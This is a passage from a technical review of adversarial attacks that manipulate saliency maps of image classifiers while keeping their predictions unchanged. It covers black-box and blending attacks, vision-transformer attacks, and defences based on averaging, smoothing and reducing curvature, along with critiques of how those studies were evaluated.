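Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, ran the same kind of attack to test their own attribution method, sharing ratio decomposition (SRD). SRD groups all the activations at one position in a layer into a vector. It credits each vector in the previous layer according to how much its contribution points in the same direction as the vector it helps form.

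They attacked 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 and compared SRD with five of the six methods from 2019, leaving out pattern attribution. They also limited the change in each colour value to 8, which the original attack did not do, and stopped the search once the mean squared change reached 0.001. Their attack has to differentiate the map, so they could test only methods that allow this. Other attackers have since steered maps without gradients.

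Kim and colleagues measured how similar the manipulated map was to the original map, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues measured its similarity to the target. A map that turned to noise would have low similarity to both, so low similarity to the original doesn't show that the attack produced the target map. SRD had the highest SSIM and Pearson correlation of the six methods, though the paper gives the per-method scores only in a chart. In the printed example, a goldfish disappeared from the other methods' maps but remained in SRD's.

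The set-up of the attack weakens this result. SRD normally ends by weighting each position by its contribution to the class being explained. Kim and colleagues set all these weights to 1 for the attack, to keep other attribution methods from influencing the comparison. The map they attacked was therefore the same for every class, so its stability is only weak evidence that SRD's explanation of a particular class is stable.

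They also kept the original weight of 10⁶ on the output term but applied it to the scores before softmax. Dombrowski and colleagues used a weight of 10 when they held those scores constant. A weight 100,000 times as large constrains the attack much more, so all six maps may look more robust than they are. The step size was 0.001 for every method, whereas the 2019 attack used 0.005 for integrated gradients and 0.0002 for LRP, and it is unknown whether 0.001 suits SRD.

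The re-run is not an independent replication either. The same three researchers had reported the experiment two years earlier in *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024), with the same number of pairs, the same limits and a goldfish as the example, so the two reports are best counted as one test.

### Vision transformers

VGG-16 and the other networks in these tests are convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector and combines information across the vectors in successive layers. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked three transformers from the CLIP family. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it classifies a photograph by finding the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

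X-Shift attacks a similarity map, not a gradient map. The map shows how close each image patch's vector is to a word's vector. The attack raises the similarity of a set of patches to a word of the attacker's choice, such as "ground", and lowers it elsewhere. Another term in its objective keeps the predicted label the same, and the attack may change only a limited number of pixels. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the map shifted from the bench to the background.

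On average, the attack changed the maps less than in the example. Babadi and Karimipour measure intersection over union, the number of top patches that two maps share divided by the number that appear in either top set. If the two sets are the same size, an intersection over union of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their patches. By this conversion, the attack left roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches in place on ImageNet, 71% to 76% on MS-COCO (a set of everyday scenes), and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k (a set of captioned photographs). The output was stable, with the largest change in any class probability averaging at most 0.004.

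An experiment that removed parts of the loss raises a further doubt. The intersection over union, where a lower value means a larger change in the map, was 0.79 with the complete loss, 0.82 with only the terms that concern the map directly, and 0.72 without the main map-steering term. The map therefore changed most without the term that was supposed to steer it. Babadi and Karimipour instead interpret these numbers as evidence that this term drives the manipulation. Including the term did increase the similarity to the attacker's word, but only by 0.004.

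The perturbations had some effect on models they were not made for. Perturbations made on the transformer with 32-pixel patches gave an intersection over union of 0.58 on that model, 0.59 on the version with 16-pixel patches and 0.63 on a larger model. Those made on the larger model gave 0.47 on that model, but 0.78 and 0.86 on the other two.

X-Shift shows that an attacker can disturb a similarity map, but it does not test whether the 2019 attack could copy a target into a transformer's gradient map. Kim and colleagues also applied their framework to vision transformers, but they ran the manipulation test only on VGG-16.

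### Whether one perturbation fools several methods

A user might compute a different saliency map from the one the attacker prepared for. Whether the attack still works then seems to depend on the method. In the alarm example, the swap that reversed most of the attributions barely changed the RevealCancel scores.

Experiments on image networks give mixed evidence on whether steering one kind of saliency map also steers another. Rieger and Hansen steered the guided backpropagation maps of 100 photographs on VGG-16 towards a target, then computed LRP maps of the same altered photographs. For most photographs, the LRP map moved much less towards the target than the guided backpropagation map did. They note that Zhang and colleagues had also found limited transfer in 2018. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues transferred from gradient maps to integrated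 gradients, which seems to contradict these results.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how far a map had moved from its original, while Rieger and Hansen measured how close it had come to the target. A perturbation that makes one method's map show a cat may change another method's map without making it show the cat. The two studies also compared different pairs of methods. Integrated gradients shares much of its calculation with the gradient map, while LRP uses its own rules. An attacker who does not know which method the user will choose can probably spoil the explanation, but has less control over what it will show.

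Rieger and Hansen proposed AGG-Mean as a defence against these attacks. It scales several saliency maps so that each sums to one, then averages them. If an attacker steers one of three maps all the way to the target and the other two don't change, the average moves only a third of the way there.

They support averaging with a short calculation. If each pixel has a true importance score, the average squared error of the individual methods equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread of the methods around that mean. For example, if the true score is 2 and three methods give 1, 2 and 6, their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average about 5.7. The mean of the three scores is 3, and its squared error is 1. This is lower than the methods' average error but higher than the best method's error. The calculation makes no assumptions about an attacker.

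In a harder test, the attacker knew which methods went into the average and attacked the average itself. Rieger and Hansen averaged gradient maps, guided backpropagation and LRP. Over 100 photographs, the combined map moved less towards the target than the map of any single method. The 2019 paper reports that attacks on the average also changed the photographs least, and presents this as further support for the defence. But it could equally mean that the search used less of the change it was allowed. Rieger and Hansen mostly kept the search settings that Dombrowski and colleagues had chosen for single methods, so an attacker who tuned the search for the average might do better.

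## Attacks that use only the model's outputs and maps

The attacks of Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. differentiate the saliency map through the network, so they require its architecture and weights. A company that wants to hide its own model's discrimination has these, but an outsider who uploads photographs to a hospital's or a cloud provider's classifier usually sees only class probabilities and sometimes a map. The outsider could train a substitute network, compute a perturbation that fools it, and try that perturbation on the original classifier. In the X-Shift tests, perturbations transferred well between some pairs of models and much less well between others.

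A black-box attack sends inputs to the model and uses only what the model returns, in this case its outputs and saliency maps. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) showed that their black-box algorithm, AttaXAI, can steer a saliency map towards a chosen target.

### Estimating a gradient from random samples

AttaXAI minimises the loss that Dombrowski and colleagues used, a weighted sum of the map's distance from the target map and the change in the output. It replaces the exact gradient of that loss with an estimate from random samples:

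1. Centre a Gaussian distribution on the photograph, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Call the centre c.
2. Draw λ images z₁ to z_λ from the distribution, send each to the model, and compute the loss L(zₖ) from the probabilities and map that come back.
3. Estimate the gradient as (1/λ) · Σ L(zₖ) · (zₖ − c)/σ².
4. Move c a small step against this gradient, adjust σ in a similar way, and return to step 2.

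The factor (zₖ − c)/σ² is the derivative of the logarithm of the Gaussian density with respect to its centre. The estimate is therefore an average of the random perturbations, each weighted by its loss. Each update moves the centre away from high-loss perturbations more strongly than from low-loss ones.

In the two-sensor alarm, suppose the readings are (0.54, 0.50), the target map is (0, 1) and σ is 0.03. The gap between the readings then has a standard deviation of 0.042 across samples, so the second reading is larger in about 17% of them. Those samples have the target map and a map loss of 0, while the others have a map loss of 2. The weighted average gives a step that lowers the first reading and raises the second. The attacker doesn't need softplus, because averaging over the samples already smooths the jump in the alarm's gradient. But at (0.90, 0.10) the gap is about 19 standard deviations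 wide, so practically every sample has the same map and the estimate gives no information about where the map changes.

The gradient estimate is also poor when there are many pixels. For a smooth loss, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is roughly √(λ/n), where λ is the number of samples and n is the number of input values. With 100 samples and 150,528 input values, it is about 0.026, where 1 means the same direction. That is about ten times the similarity for a single random direction, but each step still makes little progress for its size. A budget of 50,000 queries allows 500 such steps.

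### Results with 50,000 queries

Tamam and colleagues gave the attacker 50,000 queries per photograph. For each combination of network and attribution method, they drew 100 random pairs of images, perturbed one image in each pair and used the other's map as the target. Each set of 100 pairs required five million queries. The networks were VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. The attribution methods were the gradient map, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT.

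No altered image changed its label, and the output vectors barely moved. How closely the maps matched their targets, measured by mean squared error, depended on the method and the network:

| Network and dataset | Easiest maps to steer | Hardest maps to steer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT |
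| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Gradient, guided backpropagation | LRP, gradient times input, DeepLIFT |

On VGG-16 with ImageNet, the error for guided backpropagation was about ten times that of the other four methods. Tamam and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is the most robust of the five methods, but on Inception-v3 its maps were among the easiest to manipulate.

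The comparison between methods is also weakened by its use of squared error, which depends on how concentrated a map is. If two maps each spread a total importance of 1 evenly over m pixels, with no pixel in common, their summed squared difference is 2/m. This is ten times as large when m is 1,000 as when m is 10,000, although the maps disagree completely in both cases. If guided backpropagation produces sparser maps than the other methods, some of its apparent robustness comes from the measure. Tamam and colleagues themselves observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack look more "convincing".

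Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the average map error on VGG-16 with ImageNet by only about a third, and many runs stopped improving after roughly 25,000. These averages start at 10,000 queries, so they do not include the distance between each map and its target before the attack, which Rieger and Hansen correct for.

Meanwhile, the mean squared change to the image more than tripled, from 0.010 to about 0.033. (The last entry for Inception-v3 is 100,000 times smaller than those for the other networks and is probably a misprint.) Tamam and colleagues list closeness to the original photograph as one of three goals, but their loss includes only the map and the output, so it doesn't penalize the image for moving further from the photograph as the search continues. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared change of 0.033 means a typical change of 46 on the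 0 to 255 scale, which a viewer would probably notice. If the pixel values were divided by their standard deviation, as they normally are before entering such networks, the typical change is about 10, which is still above the usual limit of 8.

Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, draw semi-transparent coloured circles on the image. They note that attacks on individual pixels need many queries and struggle against coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. Seven numbers describe each circle's position, radius, colour and opacity, so an attacker with 100 circles would have to search over 700 numbers instead of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image. Williams et al. report better results than earlier attacks on medical and natural images.

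### Blending in another image

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack, eXIAA, that mixes a little of another photograph into the original, without a search.

The attacker first sends the original to the classifier and notes the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. From a collection of images of that class, the attacker picks the one that the classifier labels most confidently. If the original shows a dog and the runner-up is "cat", this is the most confidently recognised cat. The attacker then obtains the cat's map from the same attribution method, selects the share k of its most important positive values, and blends the cat into the dog at those positions only:

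new value = (1 − α) · original value + α · cat's value

With α = 0.06, a red value of 120 in the dog photograph and 220 in the cat photograph becomes 126.

eXIAA takes one step, but the attacker has to score the candidate images first. With 100 candidates, the attack takes 101 queries in total, and the attacker can reuse the scores in later attacks. On CIFAR-10, images from the runner-up class changed the maps at least as much as images from any other class, and images that the model classified with high confidence worked better than those it classified with less confidence. Unlike AttaXAI, eXIAA has no target map, so the attacker cannot choose what the new map will show.

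Pesce and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs from 500 classes, each with three different runner-up images. They used two classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. They tested three attribution methods, the gradient map, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several references. They varied α from 0.03 to 0.15 and k from 1% to 80%, and compared every setting with Gaussian noise.

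The measure of success is the sum of the absolute changes in all scores, divided by the total of the original map. By this measure, the attack changed the transformer's maps far more than noise did at the same setting. On ResNet-18 the gap was small, and at k = 1%, noise changed the integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did for every α.

The attack also changed the classifier's confidence more than noise did, so comparing them at the same setting favours the attack. The table below compares the attack at α = 0.03 and k = 10% with noise at the same setting and with stronger noise that changed the confidence by about as much as the attack did. Each cell gives the change in the map, followed in brackets by the average change in confidence in percentage points.

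| Model and map | eXIAA | Noise, same setting | Noise, similar confidence change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 49% (1.09) | 40% (0.43) | 53% (1.04) |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 41% (1.04) | 39% (0.43) | 55% (1.03) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 38% (1.06) | 35% (0.43) | 50% (1.04) |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 50% (0.75) | 24% (0.19) | 52% (0.75) |
| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 38% (1.13) | 13% (0.18) | 46% (1.08) |
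| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 72% (1.08) | 32% (0.18) | 86% (1.08) |

In all six rows, random noise changed the map more than the attack did when both affected the prediction about equally. The stronger noise may be easier to see, so the comparison does not show which perturbation is better hidden. Still, eXIAA's large percentages are weak evidence of a special vulnerability, since random noise can produce them too.

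### Whether the strong settings stay hidden

The strongest settings changed the transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by up to 189%. Pesce and colleagues chose values of α that make the perturbation anywhere from unnoticeable to "quite visible", so the largest map changes come from images that a careful viewer might reject.

Under the blending formula, no pixel value can change by more than α × 255, which is 7.65 at α = 0.03 and about 38 at α = 0.15. The weakest setting therefore always stays within the usual limit of 8, whatever k is, but stronger settings can exceed it where the two photographs differ a lot.

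Pesce and colleagues found high similarity between the images using SSIM, though the attack images were less similar to the originals than the noisy ones were. SSIM averages over the whole image, which can hide a local flaw. If 5% of the windows had an index of 0.6 and the rest had an index of 1, the average would still be 0.98. Neither Pesce and colleagues nor Tamam and colleagues tested whether people could tell the altered photographs from the originals.

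The change in confidence is also larger at stronger settings. At α = 0.03 it averaged at most 2.5 percentage points for every method and k. At α = 0.15 and k = 80% it reached 16.8 points for DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18. When confidence changes this much, part of the change in the map may reflect a real change in the model's behavior, as with the llama photograph.

Total absolute change is also a poor sign that the map's meaning has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues scale the maps to the same total before comparing them, but Pesce and colleagues do not. Without this scaling, if four pixels have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, doubling the scores counts as a 100% change, while reversing their order counts as only 80%. Scaling alone would still not show where the importance moved. To show that eXIAA misleads a viewer, one would need a measure that does, such as the shift in the map's centre of mass.

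### What the system has to return

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations by Noppel and Wressnegger, distinguishes attribution methods that need the model's parameters from those that need only its predictions. All the methods in the AttaXAI and eXIAA experiments need the parameters. The attackers never see these, so they depend on the system to return maps. AttaXAI needs a map with each of its 50,000 queries, and eXIAA needs at least the map of the image that the attacker blends in. Tamam and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume access to maps because deployed systems increasingly come with explanations.

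Some commercial services return explanations with their predictions. *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues used Shapley values from Google and Microsoft services to reconstruct customers' private data. The survey also explains that such services disclose more than the term "black-box" implies. For a linear model, a single returned gradient reveals all the weights. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues on handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

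An outsider who receives gradient maps could therefore copy the model and run a gradient-based attack on the copy. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries to train a copy with 81% accuracy. AttaXAI would use the same number to attack 50 photographs. An attacker with many more images would need fewer queries by copying the model, provided that perturbations made on the copy also worked on the original.

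If the system returns only probabilities, an attacker can still estimate a gradient map by changing one input value at a time. One map of a 224×224 photograph would take about 150,000 queries, three times AttaXAI's budget for a complete attack. Withholding the maps does not protect feature-removal methods such as LIME in the same way, because anyone who can query the model can compute their explanations, although each one takes many queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a query budget counts requests or model evaluations. If each LIME explanation used 1,000 evaluations, 50,000 requests would require 50 million evaluations.

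AttaXAI needs the map's numerical scores because it compares the losses of nearly identical images. A coloured overlay or a list of the five most important regions would hide many of the small differences that guide the search. A provider could also notice AttaXAI's 50,000 slightly different copies of one photograph, whereas eXIAA's queries are ordinary images.

*Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023) describes a method that also relies on the returned explanations. It recolours a photograph until the model's written explanation changes while the predicted activity stays the same. Tamam and colleagues list attacks that need no feedback from the model as an open problem, and suggest using perturbations that transfer from another model.

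## Curvature of the decision function as the cause

A gradient map consists of slopes, so a small perturbation can change it substantially only where the slopes change quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this rapid change in neural networks by the second derivatives of the class score and the large number of input values, while Dombrowski and colleagues explain it by the shape of the surface on which the output stays constant. Both explanations involve curvature, and researchers have since tested the idea by making networks less curved.

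### Second derivatives and the number of pixels

The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the class score S. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes when feature j increases. For a small perturbation δ,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model, S = w·x, the gradient is the weight vector w at every input, so the Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change the gradient map.

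The simplest model with a changing gradient applies a curved function g to one weighted sum, S = g(w·x). Its gradient is g′(w·x) times w. A small perturbation changes the importance of every feature by the same fraction, approximately

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The attacker wants w·δ to be large, so the best choice is again a signed step, δ = ε · sign(w), which makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If all d weights have the same size and the weight vector has Euclidean length 1, each weight is 1/√d in absolute value. The weighted sum then shifts by ε√d, which grows with the number of inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 12.2 for a 224×224 colour image and 1.7 for a 32×32 one. With random signs, the typical shift would be only 0.03 for either image. Ghorbani and colleagues find the same ratio between signed and random shifts in their analysis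 of influence functions.

This argument works only if g″/g′ does not shrink as images get larger. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that inputs and weights have a fixed length whatever the dimension. Fixing the length of the inputs would defeat the argument, because rescaling a larger image to the same length also shrinks the step of 8/255, and the growth with √d disappears. The weaker assumption that w·x is about the same size for large and small images is enough. This is plausible if positive and negative weights largely cancel.

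Even so, the one-layer model is too simple to explain the attacks. The perturbation that changes its gradient most also changes its score most. If g is the logistic function and w·x starts at 0, a shift of 12.2 takes the output from 0.5 to above 0.9999, which changes the prediction substantially. The pattern of the saliency map, however, stays the same. Every saliency value changes by the same fraction, so the maps before and after the perturbation are identical once each is scaled to sum to one.

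Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with score S = Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), where g is the activation function and wⱼ and vⱼ are the input and output weights of hidden unit j. They assume that the vectors wⱼ are perpendicular to each other. A perturbation of fixed length changes the gradient most when it points along the input weights of the unit with the largest |vⱼ g″(wⱼ·x)| × ‖wⱼ‖². The score changes most along the gradient, which combines the input weights of all the units. If h units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is 1/√h, so with 100 units the angle is about 84 degrees. An attacker can then change one unit's contribution to the saliency map with little effect on the score, and the importance shifts only for the features that this unit uses.

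Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in a trained network, after replacing its ReLUs with softplus and retraining it. They published a histogram of the angles, without an average, and described the two directions as orthogonal. The angle would be zero in the one-layer model, so the measurement supports the two-layer model. It is weaker evidence that networks have a special direction for attacks on saliency maps, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle.

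### The map turns as the level set bends

A level set contains all the inputs for which the model gives the same output, like a contour line on a hiking map. The steepest way uphill is at right angles to the contour. This direction stays the same along a straight contour, but at a sharp bend it can turn by 90 degrees within a few steps.

An attacker who holds the class score constant walks along such a contour, except that for a 224×224 photograph it has 150,527 dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to the level set everywhere, so its direction changes exactly as much as the level set bends. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore study the normalised gradient,

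n(x) = ∇S(x) / ‖∇S(x)‖

Dividing by the length loses nothing that matters for a saliency map, because the relative importance of the pixels stays the same.

Curvature is how much n turns per unit of distance along the level set. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so smaller circles have higher curvature. A surface in d dimensions can bend differently in different directions. At each point it has d − 1 perpendicular principal directions, and the curvature along each is a principal curvature.

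The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues applies to a network with softplus activations and to the part of the level set inside a small ball around the input p. This part must be connected, and the gradient must have at least some minimum length c > 0 on it. For any other point q on this part,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

λ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere in the region, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q within the level set. C is a constant that depends on the weights and c, and β is the softplus parameter.

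The proof has four steps:

1. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4. Applying the chain rule through all the layers gives an upper limit on the size of the Hessian, which is β times a sum of products of weight norms.
2. For two directions along the level set, the rate at which n turns is the corresponding Hessian entry divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Since the gradient has at least length c, the largest principal curvature is at most the limit from step 1 divided by c.
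4. Along the shortest path from p to q, n turns by at most |λ| per unit of distance. Adding up these turns gives the result.

The distance in the theorem is measured along the level set, and on a strongly curved surface it can be much longer than the straight line between two images. Two images that look the same can therefore be far enough apart along the level set for their saliency maps to differ drastically.

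Step 4 also explains why high curvature, though it makes the map unstable, does not make every target map reachable. Moving along a principal direction turns n only in that direction, at a rate given by the curvature along it. If only a few of the curvatures are large, small perturbations can easily turn the map in only those few directions.

### Rounding the corner of the alarm

The two-sensor alarm has the score max(x₁, x₂). The inputs with a score of 0.51 form a level set of two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (0.51, 0.51), where the curvature is infinite. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) lie on either side of this corner.

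Replacing the ReLU with softplus gives a smooth maximum, (1/β) · log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)), and rounds the corner. The gradient with respect to the first sensor becomes 1/(1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))), and the largest curvature is β/√2, where the readings are equal. The last column of the table below gives this curvature times the distance along the level set, which is the bound in the theorem.

| β | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) | Change in normalised gradient | Theorem's limit |
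|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13 |

At β = 10 the upper bound is almost exact, and the swap that reversed the real alarm's gradient moves only 5% of the importance. At β = 1,000 the gradient still flips almost completely, and the upper bound of 13 is useless because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

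For deep networks, the version of the limit based on β and the weights is far looser. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), gives a formula for the largest possible Hessian norm. For ten layers with a weight norm of 2 each and β = 1, the formula gives about 520,000. The norms measured in the paper's small CIFAR-10 networks, trained without a penalty on the Hessian, ranged from about 1 to about 500.

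The follow-up also removes two restrictions. The output no longer has to stay constant, because the new bound on the change in the unnormalised gradient along any path is the largest Hessian norm times the path's length. The follow-up also covers ReLU networks, for which the 2019 bound is infinite. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only where a path crosses a kink, and each crossing can change it by at most the product of the layers' weight norms. The total change therefore depends on how many kinks lie between the two inputs, and in the alarm example one kink is enough to change the saliency map.

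### Why integrated gradients can be harder to attack

Integrated gradients don't protect the alarm. With a baseline of (0, 0), the swap moves the attribution from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51).

The flip is complete because the baseline lies on the kink, the line x₁ = x₂, and the two paths leave it on opposite sides. With a baseline of (0.2, 0), the path to (0.51, 0.50) lies entirely on the first sensor's side, and the attribution is (0.31, 0). The path to (0.50, 0.51) crosses the kink only after 95% of its length. Its attribution is (0.286, 0.024), so the perturbation now moves less than a tenth of the attribution to the second sensor.

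More generally, all the kinks of a ReLU network without bias terms pass through the zero input or fan out from it. The gradient is then constant along any straight line from zero, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input and are exactly as fragile. Biases move the kinks away from zero, so the path from zero to a photograph crosses many of them at different points. A small perturbation of the photograph mostly shifts these crossings slightly along the path. It also moves earlier points on the path less, with the midpoint moving half as far as the photograph.

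This fits the finding of Ghorbani and colleagues that integrated gradients were the hardest maps to attack. That finding doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers only the gradient at the input itself. Wang and colleagues report that SmoothGrad is more robust, in theory and in experiments, than both the gradient map and integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path.

### Smoothing the explanation

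The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a network with a very high limit could still have stable maps. To test whether curvature is the cause, one has to lower it and see whether the maps become harder to manipulate.

Dombrowski and colleagues lowered the curvature without retraining. Their method, β-smoothing, replaces the ReLUs with softplus only when computing the saliency map, while the original network still makes the prediction. A β of around 1 worked well. On photographs they had already manipulated, lowering β brought back the original map for all the attribution methods they considered. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

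For a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are mathematically linked. Averaging the gradient over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit, and wider noise corresponds to a smaller β. In the alarm, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each reading gives the first sensor 52% of the importance at (0.51, 0.50), close to the 52.5% at β = 10. The proof covers only one layer, but the two kinds of map also look similar in deeper networks. SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 gradient computations per map, while β-smoothing needs one.

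An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 targeted attacks on gradient and LRP maps. The smoothed maps ended up further from their targets than the unsmoothed maps did, although the changes to the photographs were as large or larger. However, attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for only 200 to 500 steps for five of the six attribution methods, whereas attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500 steps for five of the six. A smoother map may need fewer steps, but a shorter attack can also make a map look more robust than it is.

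*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for SmoothGrad that does not depend on a search for perturbations. It states that the gradient averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of an input changes between two inputs by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between them, where G is the largest gradient length anywhere and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This constant is slightly too small. The function |x| has no slope steeper than 1, but its averaged gradient changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5/σ. A limit of about 0.8 × G/σ holds for every function, so the change is still bounded in proportion to the distance.

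Agarwal and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. High dimension still matters, though, because the formula uses Euclidean distance, which grows as more values change. When every value in a 224×224 image moves by 8/255, the distance is 12.2. Two averaged gradients can never differ by more than 2G, so with σ = 0.15 the limit is informative only for distances below about 0.38. Spread evenly over all the values, that distance is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and the usual attack is more than 30 times as large.

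Smoothing the explanation also changes which function it explains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) reports a test that replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with smooth activations. The network's gradient maps became almost impossible to change, but its accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 77% to 10%, the same as guessing. With β-smoothing, the user still gets the original network's prediction, but the map describes a smoothed network that may no longer be able to classify the photograph.

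### Training networks with less curvature

When the curvature is lowered during training, the map and the prediction come from the same network. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 with the same small convolutional architecture. The first, weight decay, shrinks the weights. The second trains with softplus in place of ReLU, which limits the second derivative of each unit. The third adds the squared Hessian norm to the training objective.

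Computing that norm exactly would take one backward pass for each of an image's 3,072 values, so the penalty uses an estimate. If the entries of a vector v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared length of Hv equals the squared norm of H. Computing Hv takes two backward passes, one to get the gradient and one to differentiate the dot product of v and the gradient.

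They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the maps before and after. The table shows results for some of the networks, using noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy | Hessian norm | Pearson correlation of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | undefined | 0.32 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 504 | 0.34 |
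| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 59 | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10, weak Hessian penalty | 85.7% | 57 | 0.60 |
| Softplus, β = 10, strong Hessian penalty | 85.6% | 8.5 | 0.84 |
| Softplus, β = 10, strong weight decay | 86.1% | 9.5 | 0.64 |

This is the best evidence that curvature matters, because accuracy hardly differs between the rows. A smaller β and a weak Hessian penalty are quite different interventions, but they led to nearly the same Hessian norm and stability.

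The weight-decay network doesn't fit this pattern. Its Hessian norm is close to that of the network with the strong penalty, yet its maps are much less stable, probably because weight decay also shrinks the gradient. Curvature is the Hessian divided by the gradient's length, so if the Hessian and gradient shrink together, the gradient's direction turns as fast as before. Pearson correlation ignores a map's overall scale, so it measures only the change in direction.

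The benefits extended to methods the theorem doesn't cover. When Dombrowski and colleagues combined all three techniques, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. The LRP maps were already stable in the ordinary ReLU network, so the curvature of the class score can't be the only thing that determines how stable a map is.

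The main weakness of this experiment is that the noise was random. Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarially perturbed, but they did not search for perturbations that would change the maps most. A network's maps may be stable under typical noise and still change quickly in a few directions. Wang and colleagues tested their training method, which penalises the largest principal curvature, against optimised attacks. They report that it made all the gradient-based maps more robust and took less computation than adversarial training.

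Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the principal curvatures of the surface where two class scores tie in CIFAR-10 networks. The curvature was notably larger within sets of directions found by attacking the prediction than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the training method mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy. The theorem concerns a different surface, the level set of one class score that passes through the photograph, and the study did not compute saliency maps. Its results make it plausible that curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but this has not yet been measured at the photograph.

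### Large learning rates

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) proposes training with a large learning rate to get stable maps without a penalty. The learning rate η scales how far the weights move at each training step. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½aθ² for a single weight θ, where a is the curvature. One step turns θ into (1 − ηa)θ, which is closer to the minimum only if a is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, training can settle in a minimum with curvature up to 20, but with η = 0.4 the limit is 5. Large learning rates therefore favour flat minima.

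This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while the saliency map depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are connected because a unit multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a small change in either has a similar effect. The paper proves that the expected curvature of the loss with respect to the input does not rise with the learning rate if training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth, and a certain ratio of signal size to sensitivity across the layers does not fall as the learning rate increases. The last condition is an assumption, but it held in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

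For the experiments, an attacker searched for the perturbation that turned the map furthest. The sensitivity score is the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, less a small penalty for changes in the output, so it is at most about 2. These are the results for gradient maps on Imagenette:

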